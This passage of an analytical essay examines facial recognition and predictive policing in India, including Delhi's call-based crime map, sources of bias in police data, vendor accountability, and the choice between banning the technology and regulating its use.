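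*Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions* (Jain, 2022) reports the Hyderabad police commissioner's claim that jewellery muggings fell from 1,033 a year to fewer than 50 after the city installed cameras and other technology. But the city introduced several technologies together, and he did not compare it with similar places that lacked facial recognition. Bhandari and Jain, who surveyed AI in Indian policing, describe the evidence that cameras and facial recognition reduce crime as inconclusive.

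Arrest counts have a similar weakness, because they include people the police would have caught anyway. Deterrence is a mixed benefit at a protest, where cameras that discourage violent offenders may also discourage peaceful protesters.

### Human checks

After the reports about the jailed men, the police said again that officers verify a match before acting on it, according to OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026). This check can stop a false alert from becoming an arrest, but in the example above, officers would still have to examine 1,089 people to find 90, and the other 999 would face questions only because the software was wrong.

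Some errors are easy to catch. When an official in Hyderabad scanned a female reporter's face to demonstrate the police app, it returned five possible matches with people in a criminal database, three of them men. But the Federation of American Scientists says that a human check is not enough, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on images that people also find difficult.

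Officers may also fail to act on an obvious mismatch. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how British police held a South Asian man named Choudhury in a cell for ten hours after a false match. When officers finally showed him the suspect's picture, they laughed at how little he resembled it. Joshi's argument about automation bias would apply to Indian officers who lack the training to question a match. The Wire found that the national syllabus for new sub-inspectors gives facial recognition one of its 2,620 periods.

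### Better software

NIST has found that facial recognition errors fall by about half every two years, which steadily weakens the objection that the police will pursue the wrong people. But the police may respond to better software by using it more widely, and the total number of errors can then rise. Howrah station in Kolkata, where cameras monitor the crowds, handles about a million people a day (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026, *Made in Spain*). If software there wrongly flagged 0.1% of passengers, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, as many as in the earlier example, where the crowd was a tenth the size and the error rate ten times as high.

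The privacy objection would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Protesters can now hope to stay anonymous in a crowd, partly because cameras often fail to recognise people. If the cameras stopped failing, the police could learn who attended every protest and follow the same person from one camera to the next. Delhi's police already have a contract for 6,630 cameras that makes facial recognition available on a tenth of them. The Hindu's *Explained* also warns that accurate facial recognition can still serve mass surveillance.

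Better software would therefore help most in the search for missing children, because the main problem there is that the police find so few of them. At a protest, it would spare some people a false accusation, but it would also help the police identify everyone else.

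## Predictive policing, private suppliers and Joshi's remedies

Predictive policing helps the police decide where to patrol or whom to watch before anyone reports a crime, whereas facial recognition identifies people. SFLC.in divides predictive tools into four kinds, which estimate where and when crimes will happen, who committed a known crime, who is likely to offend and who is likely to become a victim. Mistaken forecasts about people put the innocent under suspicion, which is more serious than the wasted patrols that mostly result from mistaken forecasts about places.

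SFLC.in uses the term "predictive policing" too broadly when it also applies it to AI-equipped cameras, number-plate readers and surveillance drones. Matching a face or reading a number plate involves no forecast. These tools become predictive only when police use the results to guess what someone will do next. Delhi's police came close to this at Jantar Mantar, where they treated a match with an old police file as a sign that someone might cause trouble.

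### How Delhi's crime map works

Delhi's police and a research institute of the Indian Space Research Organisation began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) in 2015. Besides CCTNS, it draws on emergency calls and archived crime data, according to SFLC.in. Bhandari and Jain list its functions as live hotspot mapping, the study of criminal behaviour patterns and suspect analysis. There is much more public evidence about the hotspot maps than about the other two functions.

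Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026) give the most detailed account in *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*. Two of them are management researchers and the third is a retired police officer. They interviewed the head of Delhi's police control room about a tool called CMap, which appears to be the same system or part of it.

The process begins when someone dials the emergency number. A call-taker records the location and details, then sends the nearest patrol vehicle. The patrol checks whether a crime has happened and, if so, hands the case to the local police station. The victim can then file a formal complaint, but police sources told the researchers that fewer than 15% of calls about street crime lead to one.

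CMap calculates the density of calls in each area over the past year, and the police update the figures monthly. The control room uses them to list the places with the most calls, and senior district officers adjust the list using local knowledge. The final list largely determines where the city's 802 patrol vehicles wait and patrol. The police do not rely on call data for serious crimes.

Sriram and colleagues report that Delhi's police use no predictive tools and that the idea is new to them, so the word "Predictive" in the system's name seems to describe an ambition. But if officers use a map of past calls to place patrols, they are already making a crude forecast, because they are assuming that next month will resemble last year.

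The researchers tested how much a real forecasting model would add. They used about 46,000 street-crime calls from October 2019 to March 2021 and a method called kernel density estimation. In its simplest form, the estimated density of crime at a place s is

f(s) = (1/N) Σ K(s − xᵢ)

where x₁ to x_N are the locations of N past calls and K is a bell-shaped curve. Each call raises the estimate most at its own location and less at places further away. The full model also estimates a separate weight for each of the past 52 weeks and gives more weight to calls made at a similar time of day.

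The researchers divided Delhi into 36,263 squares, each about 200 metres across, and compared the model's ranking of the squares with the following week's calls. The highest-ranked fifth of the city contained about 80% of the calls. However, for the evenings of one week in March 2021, a simple density map of the past year's calls captured 76%. The model may therefore improve only slightly on the kind of map the police already have.

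The 80% figure is also less precise than it sounds. A fifth of Delhi is about 300 square kilometres, and some areas have hardly any street crime. The Jaffarpur Kalan police station area, for example, recorded three incidents in ten weeks. The test measured how well the model predicted calls, not whether sending patrols to those places would prevent crime.

### Newer systems in Maharashtra and nationally

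Maharashtra's MahaCrimeOS AI mainly organises records and guides investigations. According to Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership*, the software extracts important information from complaints in PDF, audio, image or handwritten form and adapts the investigation plan to the case. CyberEye, a Microsoft partner, developed the underlying product, and MARVEL, a state-owned body, adapted it to local police procedure. After a pilot in 25 police stations, the state plans to extend the software to more than 1,100.

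Microsoft does not say that the system forecasts crime. It writes that the system "profiles persons of interest" but does not explain what a profile contains. This profiling would be a prediction about people if the software estimated who was likely to have committed an offence.

The National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID) links police files to identity, travel, telephone and bank records. Babu (2026), in *India is Building Surveillance Infrastructure on Broken Data and Bad Policing*, reports that NATGRID's chief executive wrote to state police forces in July 2025, urging them to use it "proactively" for predictive policing. By December, NATGRID was reportedly receiving 45,000 requests a month. As Babu describes it, an officer looks up the profile of someone who already seems suspicious. The software only searches, and any prediction is the officer's own. If nobody records that prediction, researchers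 can hardly test it against later events as they could a model's forecast.

### Joshi's argument about suppliers

In *AI governance in India*, Joshi argues that governments are wrong to treat buying such software as automating routine work. Turning a policy into software involves choosing which data represent "ground truth" (the facts on which decisions will rest) and what result the system should optimise, and Joshi regards these as policy choices. When a government buys the system from a company, it often leaves these choices to the supplier, and officials may understand little of the design and have little influence over it.

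Joshi adds that administrative and constitutional law constrain officials when they make policy, but few legal mechanisms apply to policy choices built into a company's software. Procurement rules are meant to make public spending transparent and efficient, and a purchase can comply with all of them without anyone asking whether those choices are good policy.

Joshi does not apply this argument to any particular police system, but it can be applied to Delhi's crime map, which uses emergency calls as its ground truth. The police prefer calls to formal complaints because they think calls better reflect the level of street crime, which is reasonable when so few victims complain formally. But a neighbourhood whose residents often call and seldom file complaints will rank higher on a map of calls than on a map of complaints. The police also have to choose what the map is for. A force that wanted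 to answer every call within ten minutes would place its vans differently from one that wanted to cover as many likely robberies as possible. These decisions affect who gets police protection and who gets police attention, so Joshi is right to call such choices policy.

Joshi's argument about private suppliers fits Delhi less well, since a government space agency helped to develop CMAPS and senior officers can change the list of patrol sites. In Tamil Nadu, the police's face-matching app was also built by a government research body, C-DAC. Public bodies can evidently hide policy choices in software without a company's help.

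Private supply makes it harder to find out who is responsible. ARTICLE 19's *India* reports that Amnesty International put 14 questions to Innefu Labs, the Delhi police's supplier. Innefu disclaimed control over how its software is used, replying only that the agency using it "is not under any obligation" to follow the vendor's terms. According to SFLC.in, police forces have often refused freedom-of-information requests about predictive systems on grounds of commercial confidence.

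### Command centres and the residents they watch

In *Smart Cities in India*, a Bot Populi essay, Joshi and Aditya Singh Chawla also criticise the Smart Cities Mission, a national urban renewal programme, for centralising data in "command and control centres", which city authorities use for surveillance. Under the programme's model policies, government departments treat the data as their property and officials decide who may use it. Residents have no say in what the city collects about them.

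The essay contrasts this with Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district full of sensors and abandoned the plan in 2020 after sustained opposition from residents. The company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic, so the case is weaker evidence for the power of public participation than the essay suggests.

Although the essay mentions law enforcement only in passing, its description fits police command centres well. ARTICLE 19 and its partners reported that a centre under construction in Hyderabad would be able to process data from up to 600,000 cameras at once. They and local volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods and estimated that these covered 53.7% of one and 62.7% of the other. SFLC.in describes a centre in Odisha that failed to detect a fatal crush at a religious festival, where investigators found that only 123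 of 275 cameras were working.

Joshi and Chawla propose a "data commons", in which residents help set the rules for collecting and sharing data about their community. They cite Barcelona and Amsterdam as cities that have tried this. It would be harder with policing, because influential residents may want the police to watch their poorer neighbours more closely. A commons would need firm protections for minorities, which the essay does not work out.

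### What fieldwork found in the data

Marda and the sociologist Shivangi Narayan studied how Delhi's police create the data used in their crime maps. Marda told Analytics India Magazine (*In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*) that they had hoped to examine datasets, models and outcomes. After spending time with the police, the two decided to start earlier in the process, with how staff take calls and what those staff assume about callers. At the time, a digital mapping division was plotting hotspots by hand, and CMAPS was to build on that work.

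Narayan's essay on the fieldwork, The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, lists three kinds of bias:

- Historical bias comes from past discrimination, which affects the records even when staff copy them accurately. Dalit and Muslim men from slums, for example, are over-represented in police registers of "habitual offenders".
- Representational bias arises when some groups appear in the data more or less often than they should. Call-takers told Narayan that people in "posh areas" don't dial the emergency number and that poor people do.
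- Measurement bias arises when a record misdescribes an event. Call-takers who expect trivial quarrels from slums may put a call in the wrong category, and their location database handles addresses in informal settlements badly.

Some of these biases distort the map in opposite directions. If rich people rarely call, poor areas will look too dangerous. But Marda also found that call-takers took calls from poorer people less seriously, which would make the same areas look too safe and could deprive their residents of protection. The fieldwork shows convincingly that the data are unreliable, but it does not measure which effect is larger.

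SFLC.in warns that such errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts a month, and the police record half of them in the one they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other. The records will show 50 thefts against 25, which appears to justify sending even more patrols to the first neighbourhood. This feedback is probably weaker in Delhi's call map, because a patrol that finds an offence does not generate a call. It is a greater danger in records that officers create themselves, such as lists of suspects.

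Tamil Nadu's face-matching app relies on records of that kind. For a doctorate on the app, Babu interviewed police officers and data entry staff. The staff were told to collect photographs of "bad characters" and "suspects", including people not involved in any case. They also left fields blank when rushed, and automatic transliteration of Tamil names into English introduced mistakes. An officer's suspicion can therefore put someone in the database, and a later match may look like independent evidence against that person.

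### Whether data can restrain officers

The best reply to these criticisms is that police officers were prejudiced before they had software, and data may limit their arbitrary choices if they must otherwise rely on instinct. Sriram and colleagues found, for example, that in one week 20 of Delhi's 191 metro stations were outside the areas of highest predicted risk between 8 pm and midnight. Police tend to treat all stations as prone to street crime, but a force that followed the data could stop sending extra patrols to those 20 at those hours.

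*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also gives the reply some support. In simulations of Baltimore, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, but in most scenarios it amplified bias faster. The results also varied by crime type and algorithm, so they do not show that a forecasting model would be fairer in Delhi.

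Data can restrain only those officers who are willing to be corrected by it. When Narayan pointed out that recent maps showed almost no crime in what a policeman had called "Muslim areas", the policeman answered that the residents went out to steal in richer areas. Some of the officers Babu interviewed admitted detaining people on "instinct" even after the app had found no match.

Software may also make officers' use of discretion less visible. Varghese argues this in *The dialectics of discretion in algorithmic governance and smart policing* (2025), a study of the police in Kerala based on interviews, official documents and discourse analysis. Varghese also argues that digital systems "insulate" junior officers from the public. If so, officers still make choices, but a citizen has less chance of finding out who made them or of arguing back. For data to work as a restraint, officers would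 at least have to record when they depart from it and why.

### Transparency and accountability in law

Joshi's two remedies, transparency and accountability fixed in law, address the problem of hidden decisions. The Mozilla Foundation only outlines them. For Delhi's crime map, transparency could mean publishing which calls the police count and how often officers alter the list of patrol sites. Accountability would also require someone with the power to order changes and a way for people to complain. According to SFLC.in, India's data protection law gives people no right to object to an automated decision or to have a human review it.

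Joshi led the research for *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership of the first wave of algorithmic accountability policies worldwide. The study found that governments apply accountability measures more consistently when the law makes them binding and institutions have clear incentives to comply. It also found that disclosures must be detailed and suited to their audience to be useful for holding an agency to account. Both findings support Joshi's insistence on law. However, the study examined the policies from the perspective of the people responsible for carrying them out, so it is better evidence of what makes agencies comply than of whether the public is better protected.

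India's experience also suggests that voluntary measures are not enough. Joshi's 2024 paper notes that Tamil Nadu issued guidelines in 2020 encouraging departments to evaluate the ethics of AI before buying it. But departments can ignore such guidelines, and police can keep withholding information on grounds of commercial confidentiality unless a disclosure law overrides those claims.

### Ban or regulated use

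Some critics object to the technology's purpose, so transparency would not satisfy them. ARTICLE 19, Amnesty International and the Internet Freedom Foundation want a total ban on the development, sale, export and use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. Marda would also abandon predictive policing, arguing that better software cannot fix the idea of using skewed past records to predict the future.

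Joshi did not call for a ban in either the 2020 statement or the 2024 paper. The paper describes its argument as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive" and recommends, in general terms, more democratic participation and reforms to administrative, constitutional, data protection and competition law. These proposals neither require nor rule out a ban on some uses. Full disclosure and auditing might meet Joshi's concerns about a crime map, but publishing every detail of a system that scans protests live would not make it less intrusive.

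The Vidhi Centre argues for regulated use of facial recognition in *Adopting the Framework* (2023), a paper funded by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. It accepts that the technology can speed up existing processes, but holds that efficiency alone does not justify it and that its use needs clear checks and balances and should be voluntary and based on consent. The paper's case study is an airport boarding scheme, where passengers can choose to show a paper ticket instead. Police cannot offer that choice to a suspect or a passing crowd, so applying the consent rule literally to police would prohibit them from scanning faces live.
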